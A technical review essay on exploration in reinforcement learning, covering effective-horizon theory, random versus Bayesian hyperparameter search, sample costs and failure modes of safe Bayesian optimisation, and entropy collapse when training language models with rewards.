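|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77 percent of the environments where playing randomly after each possible move shows which move is best, and 29 percent of the others. Random play can show this because a move towards the goal also makes later random moves more likely to reach it.

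The counts need some care because the environments are not all independent. Eight are the game Breakout, cut off after different numbers of moves. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the property holds in any task whose only reward is for reaching a goal, which includes all 33 grid mazes. Without the mazes, it holds in 71 of 122 environments, or 58 percent.

The ten junctions show why the property is not enough for fast learning. Suppose there is no stairwell and the robot is rewarded only at the goal. If it acts at random after taking the right door at junction 1, it reaches the goal once in 512 attempts on average, whereas it never does after taking the wrong door. The right door therefore has the higher value, but the robot needs hundreds of attempts to detect the difference.

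### The effective horizon

To measure this difficulty, Laidlaw and colleagues designed a simple algorithm called GORP, short for "greedy over random policy":

1. From the start, the agent tries each action m times, playing at random to the end of the episode each time.
2. It adopts the action with the highest average return as its first move.
3. It repeats the test from the next state to choose its second move, and continues until it has chosen every move.

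If single actions are not informative enough, the agent tries every sequence of k actions before it starts to play at random. With A actions and T moves per episode, the whole procedure takes T² · Aᵏ · m steps. This equals

T² · A^H, where H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon, H, is the smallest value given by any k and m for which GORP has at least a 50% chance of finding the best policy. It replaces the full length T in the exponent of the worst-case formula.

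Suppose the robot at the ten junctions earns a point for every correct door. The right door at junction 1 earns it at least one point, and nearly two on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on), while the wrong door earns it none. One attempt through each door is enough to show which is right, so m is 1 and H is 1 + log₂(1) = 1. GORP learns the whole route in 20 attempts. The result is the same if the robot gets all its points at the end of the attempt, because GORP compares only totals.

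If the only reward is at the goal, GORP has a slightly better than even chance of choosing all ten doors correctly after 512 attempts through each door. H is then about 1 + log₂(512) = 10, which equals the number of doors on the route. Random trial works in the first version because the robot's score rises before it has solved the whole task.

For Freeway, an upper bound of 8.1 on the effective horizon gives an estimate of about 18 million steps. That is more than ten times what the standard algorithms needed, but far closer to the actual number than 10²⁵. Across the environments that PPO solved, predicted and actual step counts had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the best of four other formulas. Predictions were typically off by a factor of about 31, so the effective horizon is better for ranking tasks by difficulty than for forecasting training time.

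GORP can also draw its random actions from a policy with prior knowledge, such as one trained on human games. If that policy succeeds by chance more often, GORP needs fewer attempts, which is one reason to expect language models to be good starting points.

Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge several limits. An engineer can't calculate the effective horizon without a full table of the environment, so it is mostly useful for explaining results after the fact. The episodes in their collection last only 10 to 200 moves. The theory also doesn't account for generalisation, the ability to apply what works in one state to similar ones. In a version of Pong with 30 moves, the effective horizon predicted about five billion steps and GORP took more than 80 million, but PPO needed fewer than 500,000. A likely reason is that PPO learned once how to hit the ball and reused the skill in every rally.

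### Adding chance to the environment

GORP learns a fixed sequence of actions, which is little use if the same action can have different results. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, therefore added randomness to the same 155 environments. At each step, the environment had a 25 percent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Even so, in more than half of the environments, always choosing the action with the highest value under the random policy achieved at least 95 percent of the best possible return.

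Their new algorithm, SQIRL, still collects its data by random play, but trains a neural network to estimate the values so it can act in states it has never seen. PPO solved 96 of the altered environments, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. A third standard algorithm, DQN, which learns action values with a neural network and explores by epsilon-greedy, solved 76. SQIRL solved 85 percent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve.

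This is good evidence that the standard algorithms succeed for much the same reason as SQIRL, although the researchers gave SQIRL an advantage by searching for the best k and m separately in each environment. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding the standard algorithms, not as a practical replacement for them.

### Breadcrumbs that lead the wrong way

Frequent rewards help only if they point in the right direction. Dann and colleagues measure this with the myopic exploration gap, which concerns an agent that explores by making small random departures from its current policy π. For an environment with a finite list of states, the gap is the largest value, over all alternative policies π′, of

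α = (return of π′ − return of π) / √c

The number c is at least 1 and measures how thinly exploration covers the two policies. If c is 100, neither policy takes any action in any state more than 100 times as often as the exploring agent does. The gap is large when a clearly better policy is close to the current one. The number of episodes in which the agent can keep using poor policies grows at most as 1/α², apart from some other factors. Dann and colleagues prove that epsilon-greedy can't do much better in general.

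In the paper's example, an agent has to cross a grid in 13 moves to reach a reward of 1. Suppose it has four actions and an ε of 0.2, so it takes each action it rates as inferior 5 percent of the time. If the only reward is at the goal, 1/α² can be as large as 4 × 20¹³, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. If every third square of the right path also has a small reward of 1/26, the agent never has to change more than three moves to earn a little more, and 1/α² falls to at most 26² × 20³, or about 5 million. But if the small rewards lead to the wrong corner, the agent learns to follow them and gets stuck there, where α is as small as it was without them.

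Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan object that the myopic exploration gap is often far too pessimistic. They describe a fork where one branch earns T points in total and the other earns T − 1. The agent can tell from the first reward which branch is better, so the effective horizon is 1. But if the agent settles on the worse branch, it would have to change every move to discover the other, and the bound based on the myopic exploration gap becomes exponential.

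The two measures apply to different algorithms. GORP tests every action from the start before it commits to one, so it can't be trapped by behavior it has already learned. Epsilon-greedy can be, so the warning about distracting rewards is justified for it even if the bound is loose. Laidlaw and colleagues left the gap out of their comparison because they had no easy way to calculate it, so their results don't show how often such traps occur.

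Dann and colleagues also identify a case in which random trial is reliably efficient. If actions do not affect which state comes next, as when a news site shows one article to each new visitor, a wrong choice cannot limit the agent's later choices. The factor c is then at most A/ε, or 100 with ten articles and an ε of 0.1, however many visitors arrive.

### Random search against a model of the scores

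The usual alternative to random search for tuning hyperparameters is Bayesian optimisation, a form of directed exploration. After each trial, the program updates a model, often a Gaussian process, of how the score depends on the settings. It then tries settings whose predicted score is high or uncertain.

*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) reports on a public contest in 2020, in which 65 teams submitted programs that tuned machine-learning models on 60 hidden problems. Each program had 128 trials per problem, in 16 rounds of eight. A score of 0 meant doing no better than a single random guess, and 100 meant finding the best known settings every time.

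| Method | Average score | Random trials needed for the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Winning program | 93.5 | 15,512 |
| Best existing package | 88.9 | 2,756 |
| Weakest existing package | 76.9 | 156 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 |

Random search would need about 121 times as many trials to match the winner, and 61 of the 65 teams beat random search. All of the top 20 used a model of the scores. The weakest package used an evolutionary method, which generates new settings from earlier good ones, and was hardly better than random search.

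Random search scored lower partly because its results were occasionally very poor. Its median score was 88.7, compared with 99.2 for the winner, a much smaller gap than the one between their averages. Individual models can also fail badly, and every team in the top ten combined several methods. One program that took half its suggestions from each of two existing packages scored 92.9, while the packages scored 88.9 and 88.1 on their own.

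Random search also did worse in more recent tests, though by a smaller margin. *tidyHEBO* (Zhukov, Shaburova and Antonets, 2026) compared four methods on 108 tuning problems. HEBO, the method behind the 2020 winner, scored 93.3, the paper's revision of it 92.6, a conventional form of Bayesian optimisation 89.7, and random search 86.7. Random search was about twice as far from a perfect score as HEBO. These scores are not directly comparable with those from the contest, because the problems were different and the programs suggested one trial at a time.

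Random search caught up with the conventional method on one problem, a search for materials with an unusual elastic property. Nearly all the candidates have similar scores, and the good ones lie in a tiny region, so a model fitted to the scores learns almost nothing about where to find them. A combination lock that shows only the final reward poses the same difficulty. The revised version of HEBO still clearly beat random search on the materials problem, so the conventional method's failure depended on its model as well as on the task.

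Directed search also loses some of its advantage when many trials run at once, because the program must choose each one without seeing the others' results. When Zhukov and colleagues let their program suggest up to four trials per round, a measure of its loss during the search typically rose by 10 percent, and with up to 16 it rose by 34 percent. Random search doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use results to choose trials. But the programs in the 2020 contest had to suggest eight trials at a time, and the best of them still won easily.

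In *carps*, Benjamins, Graf and colleagues (2025) point out that random search works on every type of tuning task they consider, including those with several goals or with approximate trials that use fewer resources. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) recommends random search as a baseline for judging new methods.

More random trials do not always give a better result. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) compares random search with a list of 200 combinations of settings, chosen in advance because they did well on artificial data sets. The list gave better results on average than a random search over 4,000 combinations, which required training twenty times as many models. Random search did best with 500 to 750 combinations and then got slightly worse. With thousands of candidates, some score well on the validation data by luck, and the search picks them. This can happen in any long search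 that relies on the same data, but it happens sooner in random search because random search needs more trials.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Games with rare rewards are the clearest case against random trial. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to fetch a key before scoring anything. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan included a version that lasts 15 moves, with 18 possible actions at each, because ten moves were too few to earn any reward. This version has the helpful property that acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal. But the upper bound on its effective horizon is 8.2, which implies an upper bound of more than four trillion steps.

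The same version has only about 8,500 states. The directed algorithm R-MAX assumes that every untried action gives the highest possible reward, and plans a route to the nearest one. In an environment without chance, it needs at most S · A · T steps, where S is the number of states. That is about 2.3 million steps for this version. However, R-MAX has to keep a table of every state, which is impossible in the full game.

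Methods that work without such a table have since beaten human scores on the full game. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which generates its own reward for reaching unfamiliar states, passed the standard human score on all 57 games of the Atari benchmark, including Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore, published in 2021, also beat human scores on that game. It records promising places, returns to one of them, and explores from there. In its simplest form it explores with random actions, which are good enough because the agent does not have to repeat the whole journey by chance.

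### Cheap attempts and harmless failures

Whether an inefficient search matters depends on how long each trial takes. If a trial takes one second, the 15,512 random trials needed to match the 2020 winner take a little over four hours on one computer. An engineer may prefer that to setting up and checking a more complicated program. If a trial takes an hour, the winner's 128 trials take about five days, while the random trials take about 21 months.

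Failure must also be harmless. The games in these studies restart after every mistake, and a bad choice of settings wastes only computing time. None of the results shows that random trial is acceptable where a mistake does lasting damage, even if the agent gets many early signs of success. Suppose the stairwell is back at junction 7 and the robot gets a point for every correct door. The points help GORP learn the route quickly, but they don't reveal the stairwell in advance. GORP compares the doors at each junction by opening both, so it is certain to fall by the time it has tested junction 7.

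## What limits on risk cost, and when they fail

An agent needs some limit on risk if it can discover a stairwell only by falling down it. But a limit also rules out trials the agent would have learned from. Supporters and critics disagree about how much learning these limits prevent, and about what happens when the assumptions behind them are false.

### The price of a strict limit

The number of samples an agent needs to learn under a limit on harm depends on how strictly it has to keep the limit. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, work out how many samples it needs to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best permitted one. For each sample, the agent chooses a state and an action, and a simulator returns the next state. The final policy may exceed the permitted harm by up to ε under a relaxed limit, but not at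 all under a strict one.

With S states, A actions and a planning horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the number of samples grows as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

no limit, or a relaxed limit: S · A · H³ / ε²

strict limit: S · A · H⁵ / (ζ² · ε²)

Here ζ is the slack, the gap between the limit and the harm that the safest policy causes. In the worst case, a relaxed limit adds nothing to the amount of data needed to learn, while a strict one multiplies it by (H/ζ)². If H is 100, that factor is 4 for a slack of 50 and 10,000 for a slack of 1. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

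Slack, the gap between the limit and the harm the safest policy causes, matters because the agent can only estimate harm and so has to aim slightly below the limit. Suppose the limit is 5 units, the safest policy causes 3, and the agent aims for 4.9. Starting from a policy that causes 5, it can use the safest policy in 5 percent of episodes, which reduces the reward by at most 5 percent. If the limit were 3.1, the same margin of 0.1 would mean the agent had to use the safest policy in every episode. To keep most of the reward, it would need a smaller margin and therefore a more accurate estimate of harm. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

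Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove matching results for agents that learn by acting, without a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has the same factor of 1/ζ² for agents that maximise their average reward per step. These results concern the final policy. In Liu and colleagues' method, that policy is a random mixture of all the policies the agent used during training, some of which may exceed the limit.

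Preventing harm during training usually requires prior knowledge as well as samples. Liu and colleagues mention earlier methods that assume a known safe action in every state. In *Safe-support Q-learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) aim to keep the agent out of unsafe states throughout training, but they collect data with a policy that already stays within the safe set.

### Agents with and without limits

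Worst-case theorems do not show how much reward an agent loses on ordinary tasks when its risk is limited. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Agents with a Lagrangian penalty stayed close to the limit but earned less reward than agents without a limit, which earned more by acting unsafely. Constrained policy optimisation, which had kept close to its limit in the 2017 experiments, often exceeded it in Safety Gym.

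*Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison that covers robots that see only camera images. A trained policy proposes a plan several steps long, a second network predicts where the plan will lead, and a third scores the risk. If the risk is acceptable, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise, the program evaluates 385 alternatives inside the predictive model and picks the acceptable one closest to the original.

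One task was to move a jointed arm to a target without crossing forbidden zones:

| Method | Reached the target | Reached it safely | Broke a safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 81.5% | 8.5% | 84.5% |
| Policy retrained to account for risk | 48.2% | 10.3% | 73.7% |
| Switching to a recovery mode | 68.2% | 50.5% | 22.0% |
| Risk-triggered search | 79.7% | 50.2% | 37.8% |

After retraining, the arm reached the target about two fifths less often and was only slightly safer. The last two methods had almost the same share of safe arrivals. The recovery method broke fewer limits but reached the target less often.

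The effect of limiting risk on arrivals varied between tasks. In a maze, risk-triggered search raised the arrival rate from 57 to 81 percent. On two tasks in which robots handle objects, it hardly changed the share of safe arrivals, which rose from 97.5 to 97.9 percent on one and stayed near 76 percent on the other. Retraining did best on the first of these two tasks, with 99 percent.

Caution can also make a robot stall. When a robot is heading for a wall, the smallest change that avoids a collision is often to stop. Deng and colleagues changed how the program measures the distance between plans, adding a penalty for slowing down to favor moving along the wall over stopping. In the maze, this reduced stops from 2.1 to 0.7 per run and raised safe arrivals from 72 to 76 percent, but violations also rose from 7.6 to 9.1 percent.

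### Directed and random trials under a limit

Limits do not settle how an agent should choose its trials. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, compare directed and random commands in a machine with a safety filter. The filter replaces each proposed command with the nearest one it can show to be safe. In one of their examples, a car follows another at a distance z and a speed v, and its safety margin is

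h = z − 1.8v

At 50 metres and 20 metres per second, the margin is 14. The filter requires the margin to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero.

When a car's controller has little data on how the brakes respond, there may be no command that is certain to meet the safety rule. Suppose the rule lets the safety margin shrink by at most 1 per second. The data allow a change of between −2 and 0 per second under light braking, and between −3 and +4 under hard braking, so either command might break the rule. Capone and colleagues' method tries hard braking because its best possible result is higher (+4, compared with 0), then measures what happens and updates the model. This applies optimism under uncertainty to safety instead of reward.

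If the car takes measurements often enough, it provably has a high probability of finding a safe command before its margin runs out. The proof assumes a known limit on how fast the car's state can change, a known bound on the complexity of its physics, and, in every state, a command that is safe by some margin.

Capone and colleagues compared this rule with commands drawn uniformly at random, running 100 simulations per setting for a car and a four-rotor drone. The directed commands led to fewer failures, although both methods sometimes failed when measurements were infrequent. Better targeting made the machines safer in this case because the goal was to learn which commands were safe.

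Deng and colleagues asked a related question about when to be careful. They let the program search for alternatives at no more than half of its decisions, and compared three ways of choosing the moments. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of runs that arrived safely and the second is the percentage that broke a limit:

| When the program searches | Two rooms | Jointed arm | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
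| At random moments | 77 / 18 | 25 / 66 | 73 / 26 |
| At regular intervals | 83 / 12 | 32 / 57 | 78 / 21 |
| When it predicts danger | 83 / 11 | 49 / 39 | 84 / 16 |

Using predicted danger to choose when to search worked much better than choosing at random, but searching more often did not always help. In the maze, lowering the cap on searches from every decision to half of them raised safe arrivals from 76 to 84 percent, because the robot took fewer detours and ran out of time less often. It also raised violations from 9 to 16 percent, so whether the lower cap is an improvement depends on how bad a violation is. The tests show the value of well-timed caution, but they did not measure its effect on learning because the networks did not learn during them.

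Limits on risk can work on real machines with little loss of performance. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022) compares safe Bayesian optimisation with ordinary Bayesian optimisation and two other search methods. One of these, CMA-ES, tries random variations around good settings. CMA-ES and the Bayesian methods were all effective at improving the beam, but the safe versions were much less likely to violate a limit and so interrupted the beam less. Some versions also limited the size of each change, because the accelerator's feedback systems may not keep up with a large one. This made tuning faster and more stable.

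### One wrong number

The guarantees of safe Bayesian optimisation depend on numbers that someone must supply. In the earlier nerve stimulator example, the doctor knew that the scores of neighbouring settings differed by at most 1. Suppose that for another patient the doctor assumes a difference of at most 0.5, but the score actually falls by 1 with each notch. As before, the score must be at least 2, and a first trial at setting 1 gives 4.8, accurate to within 0.5.

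| Setting | Lowest score the program considers possible | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The program counts all five settings as safe. SafeOpt then tries the most uncertain one, setting 5, which is the worst. The measurement at setting 1 did not reveal the error, because it fits both the true slope and the assumed one. With the correct limit of 1, the program would have gone no further than setting 3. If the doctor had assumed a more cautious limit of 3, setting 2 could have scored as little as 1.3, and the program would never have left setting 1.

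An overconfident model has the same effect. Suppose a Gaussian process predicts a score of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the program allows for errors of two standard deviations, the lowest plausible score is 2.4 and the setting passes. If it allows for three, the lowest plausible score is 1.6 and the setting fails. SafeOpt's proof derives the number of standard deviations from B, the bound on how complex the unknown function is, so its guarantee doesn't cover a number that an engineer picks by habit.

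### How often SafeOpt breaks its promise

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that all the implementations of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of used such rules of thumb. They tested the most common one, two standard deviations, on 100 random functions with 10,000 data sets each. In 27 percent of cases, the true function left the predicted range somewhere, although the measurements covered only a quarter of the interval they checked.

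They then ran SafeOpt itself on 100 functions whose true complexity was 10, with 10,000 runs of 20 trials on each. For the versions that calculate their multiplier from B, they set the permitted chance of any violation at 1 percent:

| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Same, on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
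| B too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B correct (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

SafeOpt's guarantee limits the violation rate on each function separately. When the bound B was too low, the rate averaged 0.9 percent across functions, which is within the limit, but on the worst function it was 13 times the limit. The correct bound prevented violations, but nearly a third of runs never started, and doubling that bound more than doubled the share that never started.

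The correct bound measures complexity in an abstract space of functions, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive it from what they know about a machine. Engineers also cannot tune it by trial and error, because the trials would already have to be safe.

The problem persists. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that many studies fix the settings of their Gaussian process in advance, and that it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) makes a similar criticism of algorithms that fix the multiplier.

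### Replacing the assumption

Fiedler and colleagues' remedy, LoSBO, bases safety only on the slope limit L and a bound E on measurement error. After a measurement y at setting x, another setting x′ counts as safe if

y − E − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h

where h is the lowest acceptable score. The Gaussian process still chooses among the safe settings, but a mistake in it can no longer make an unsafe setting look safe. An engineer can tune the model freely, and if L and E are correct, safety is certain. In the tests above, LoSBO caused no violations, almost always started exploring and reached a final performance of 90.9 percent.

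This does not solve the doctor's problem, since the stimulator example uses this rule and fails because L is wrong. In the experiments, the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10 percent, which no real user could do. Still, a limit on slope has a physical meaning, so an engineer can sometimes derive one from the laws of physics or a detailed simulation. Fiedler and colleagues have not proved that LoSBO explores thoroughly, and they suspect that in some unusual cases it would not.

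Another approach is to estimate the complexity bound from the data, as *PACSBO* (2024) proposed. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generated many random functions that fit the measurements so far, and set the bound high enough to cover nearly all of them. By their theorem, 64 random functions give 99 percent confidence that the bound has at least a 90 percent chance of being high enough. They used the method to tune policies in simulators and to balance a real pendulum. But the theorem assumes that the true function's complexity comes from the same distribution as the random functions' complexity. If the true function is unusually jagged, the bound may still be too low.

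A program can also correct itself when it breaks the limit too often. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a method that keeps a running tally and adds

η · (violation − α)

after each trial. Here "violation" is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, α is the permitted rate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. A higher tally makes the program more cautious. If α is 0.1 and η is 1, an unsafe trial adds 0.9 and a safe one subtracts 0.1, so it takes nine safe trials to offset one violation. This can work without a correct complexity bound, but the program has to cause violations to find out that it is too bold. That is acceptable for a failed test run, but not for a fall that destroys the robot.

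*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) presents new uncertainty bounds and a safety theorem that covers every trial. Like SafeOpt, its method still needs a starting set known to be safe.

### Harms nobody scored and worlds that change

Even a correct guarantee covers only the harm that the designer measures. Suppose a delivery robot's cost function counts only collisions. The robot can stay within its limit while blocking a wheelchair ramp, and a stricter limit may make it wait there more often.

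Deng and colleagues measured the gap between reaching a goal and reaching it safely in a simulation with two rooms. Without a limit on risk, the robot reached its goal in 203 of 300 runs, a 68 percent success rate by conventional scoring. But the simulator let the robot slide along any wall it hit, and 89 of those 203 runs broke the researchers' limits on collisions, so only 38 percent of all runs reached the goal safely. The robot's training did not discourage collisions, because its objective depended only on how close it ended up to the goal.

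Cohen and Hutter's guarantee does cover harms that nobody has named, but it may require an extremely pessimistic agent.

Safety evidence can also go out of date. In SafeOpt, the safe set never shrinks and the range of possible scores at each setting never widens. If a patient's muscle response weakens by 1 point, a setting that once scored at least 2.3 may now score 1.3, below the safety threshold of 2, but the program still lists it as safe. A designer could let old evidence expire. If scores drift by at most 0.1 a day, a setting that scored at least 4.3 will stay above the threshold for about three weeks. But the limit on drift is another assumption that may be wrong. The evidence used in conformal policy control can also go out of date.

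A change in what the robot sees can make a safety method counterproductive. When Deng and colleagues halved the resolution of the camera images in the two-room task, safe arrivals with risk-triggered search fell to 56.5 percent, compared with 62 percent for the robot with no limit. The blurred doorway made the program too cautious. The search still helped in the other five tests with altered images.

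### A false promise or none

Defenders of risk limits reply that random trial has no safety guarantee at all. In Fiedler and colleagues' experiments, the safety threshold lay slightly below each function's average, so a large share of settings was unsafe. If that share was two fifths, 20 settings picked at random would all be safe in only about one run in 27,000. SafeOpt with the rule of thumb, which has no valid guarantee, avoided violations in 96 percent of runs, and in 71 percent on the worst function. A limit based on false assumptions can therefore still prevent most of the harm that random trial would cause.

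Critics answer that this comparison ignores who would use each method. No clinic would let a program pick nerve-stimulator settings at random, so such a program would harm nobody. A promise of 99 percent safety might persuade a clinic to treat 1,000 patients, with about 10 expected to suffer an unsafe trial. If the complexity bound were too low and every patient resembled the worst function in the experiments, about 134 would. None of these experiments tested how people respond to a safety guarantee, so the size of this effect is unknown.

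Both arguments apply at the ten junctions. Suppose the designer tells the robot that only junction 7 is dangerous, but the stairwell is at junction 8. The robot asks its mentor for help at junction 7 and tries doors freely everywhere else, so it has a 1/2 chance of falling. A robot that picks every door at random would have a 4/5 chance of falling before it reached the goal. The robot with the false map is safer, but an owner who trusts the map may send his only robot. If he knew it would pick doors at random, he would probably keep it at home.

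## Exploration by language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. It therefore has some knowledge of the world before it starts exploring, and can often tell where a door labelled "stairs" leads without opening it. Most of the robots and game-playing programs in the earlier experiments had no such knowledge. Agents built on language models explore during training, when engineers adjust the network after each round of trials. They also explore in later use, when the network stays fixed and the agent learns only from the text in its input.

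### Sampling answers and rewarding the good ones

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program draws one at random according to these probabilities. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the probabilities are the policy.

Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the results. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats these steps:

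1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0.
3. It works out each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the network so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in the others less likely.

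Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, used a group of eight answers to each question. If two of the eight were correct, each correct answer had an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight were correct or all were wrong, the model could learn nothing from comparing them, so Cui and colleagues dropped the question.

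This is random trial, because the answers are drawn by chance rather than chosen for what the model would learn from them. It works because the model's guesses are already good, just as random play in games is more effective when it starts from an informed policy. Suppose a solution needs 20 particular tokens in a row. A program that drew evenly from 100,000 tokens would find it once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 80 percent finds it once in 87 attempts, so about one in eleven groups of eight attempts contains a correct answer. Prior knowledge therefore lets random trial solve harder problems, but some remain out of practical reach. If the model solves a question once in a million attempts, it needs about 125,000 groups for one success.

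### Why variety collapses

Training of this kind tends to reduce the randomness it depends on. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 80 percent of the time and by drawing a diagram 20 percent of the time. The entropy of that choice is 0.50 nats. It falls to 0.33 if algebra receives more reward and its share rises to 90 percent, but rises to 0.61 if the diagram receives more reward and its share rises to 30 percent.

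Cui and colleagues derive the general rule for a policy stored as a simple table of probabilities:

change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov( log π(a|s), π(a|s) · A(s, a) )

Here η is the learning step size and A is the advantage. The covariance, Cov, is positive when more likely actions tend to have higher advantages. This is usually true for a language model, since its high-confidence answers are more often correct. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, the covariance stayed positive throughout and entropy kept falling. The covariance was larger on easy questions than on hard ones.

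Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters for 2,400 steps each. On average, 73 percent of the loss of entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800 the figures were 94 and 93 percent, so the last two thirds of the training achieved very little. In runs where nobody intervened to protect entropy, accuracy R closely followed

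R = −a · exp(H) + b

where H is the entropy and a and b depend on the model and the data. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, accuracy is 37 percent when entropy is 0.5 and 48 percent when it is 0.1. At zero entropy it reaches its ceiling, b − a, which is 50 percent.

A model near zero entropy gives nearly the same answer eight times. All eight then usually earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) also notes that low entropy limits how much further training can change the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

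### Entropy bonuses and what has replaced them

The obvious remedy is to reward varied choices with a bonus of α · H, as maximum-entropy methods do. Cui and colleagues tried four values of α. At 0.0001 and 0.001, the bonus hardly affected entropy, and at 0.01, entropy exploded. At 0.005, entropy was stable, but the model did no better than with other methods. A penalty for moving away from the original model also kept entropy stable but reduced accuracy.

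A uniform distribution over tokens is a crude target for exploration, because most tokens make no sense in a given context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is about 11.5 nats, and a model anywhere near it would write gibberish. Variety is useful at only a few points in a text. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is higher at words that set the direction of an argument, such as "because" and "however", and where a model checks its own work.

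Cui and colleagues therefore looked for the tokens most responsible for the loss of entropy. On the first training step, the 0.02 percent of tokens with the highest covariance had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. One of their methods leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens out of each update, and the other penalises large changes in the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe*, part of the documentation for a training library, reports average improvements over GRPO of 2.0 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 6.4 points for one with 32 billion. The larger model gained about 15 points on AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

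Later work shows that a model can become more accurate without losing entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used an entropy bonus that applies only when entropy is below its level before training, and that grows for as long as entropy stays there. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way kept improving on AIME problems while its entropy stayed near the starting level, and it overtook the same model trained without the bonus. This is consistent with Cui and colleagues' formula, which describes runs without intervention, but it means that an intervention can raise the ceiling on accuracy. The evidence is narrower, since Jin and colleagues trained one model and Cui and colleagues trained 11.

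Entropy is also a poor measure of how well training is going. In Jin and colleagues' runs, its correlation with average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a programming test to 0.63 on an instruction-following test. The chance that at least one of 64 answers was correct rose with entropy on all five mathematics tests, though the correlation was as low as 0.13 on one. Models that lost more entropy also became more overconfident, giving higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers. This makes them less suited to directed exploration, which needs calibrated uncertainty.

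A small change to GRPO can prevent the entropy collapse. The algorithm normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20 percent in one round. A token at 60 percent can therefore gain 12 percentage points, but one at 1 percent can gain only 0.2, so rare tokens become more likely only slowly, even when they lead to success. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit to 28 percent, entropy increased instead of collapsing.

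Entropy matters most while the model is still learning. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), runs with low entropy throughout did worse, while runs whose entropy differed only in the last steps did about equally well. Fixing numerical errors in training was enough to reach 79 percent on the normal tasks and 71 percent on the harder ones in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps by writing code. *STARE* (2026) describes a method that holds entropy near a target by changing how much unlikely tokens count. The method kept training stable for thousands of steps and beat several earlier methods by 4 to 8 percent on AIME problems.

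Other methods reward unusual results instead of varied wording. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes bonuses for answers that a model has rarely given. The model cannot get these bonuses just by rephrasing an answer. They resemble the state-entropy reward for rarely visited places.

### Five buttons in a conversation

A language-model agent can explore after training by trying an action, reading the result and choosing again. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested this with a bandit problem in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 chose repeatedly among five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. In more than 60 percent of runs with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button early and never chose it again in the rest of the 500 rounds.

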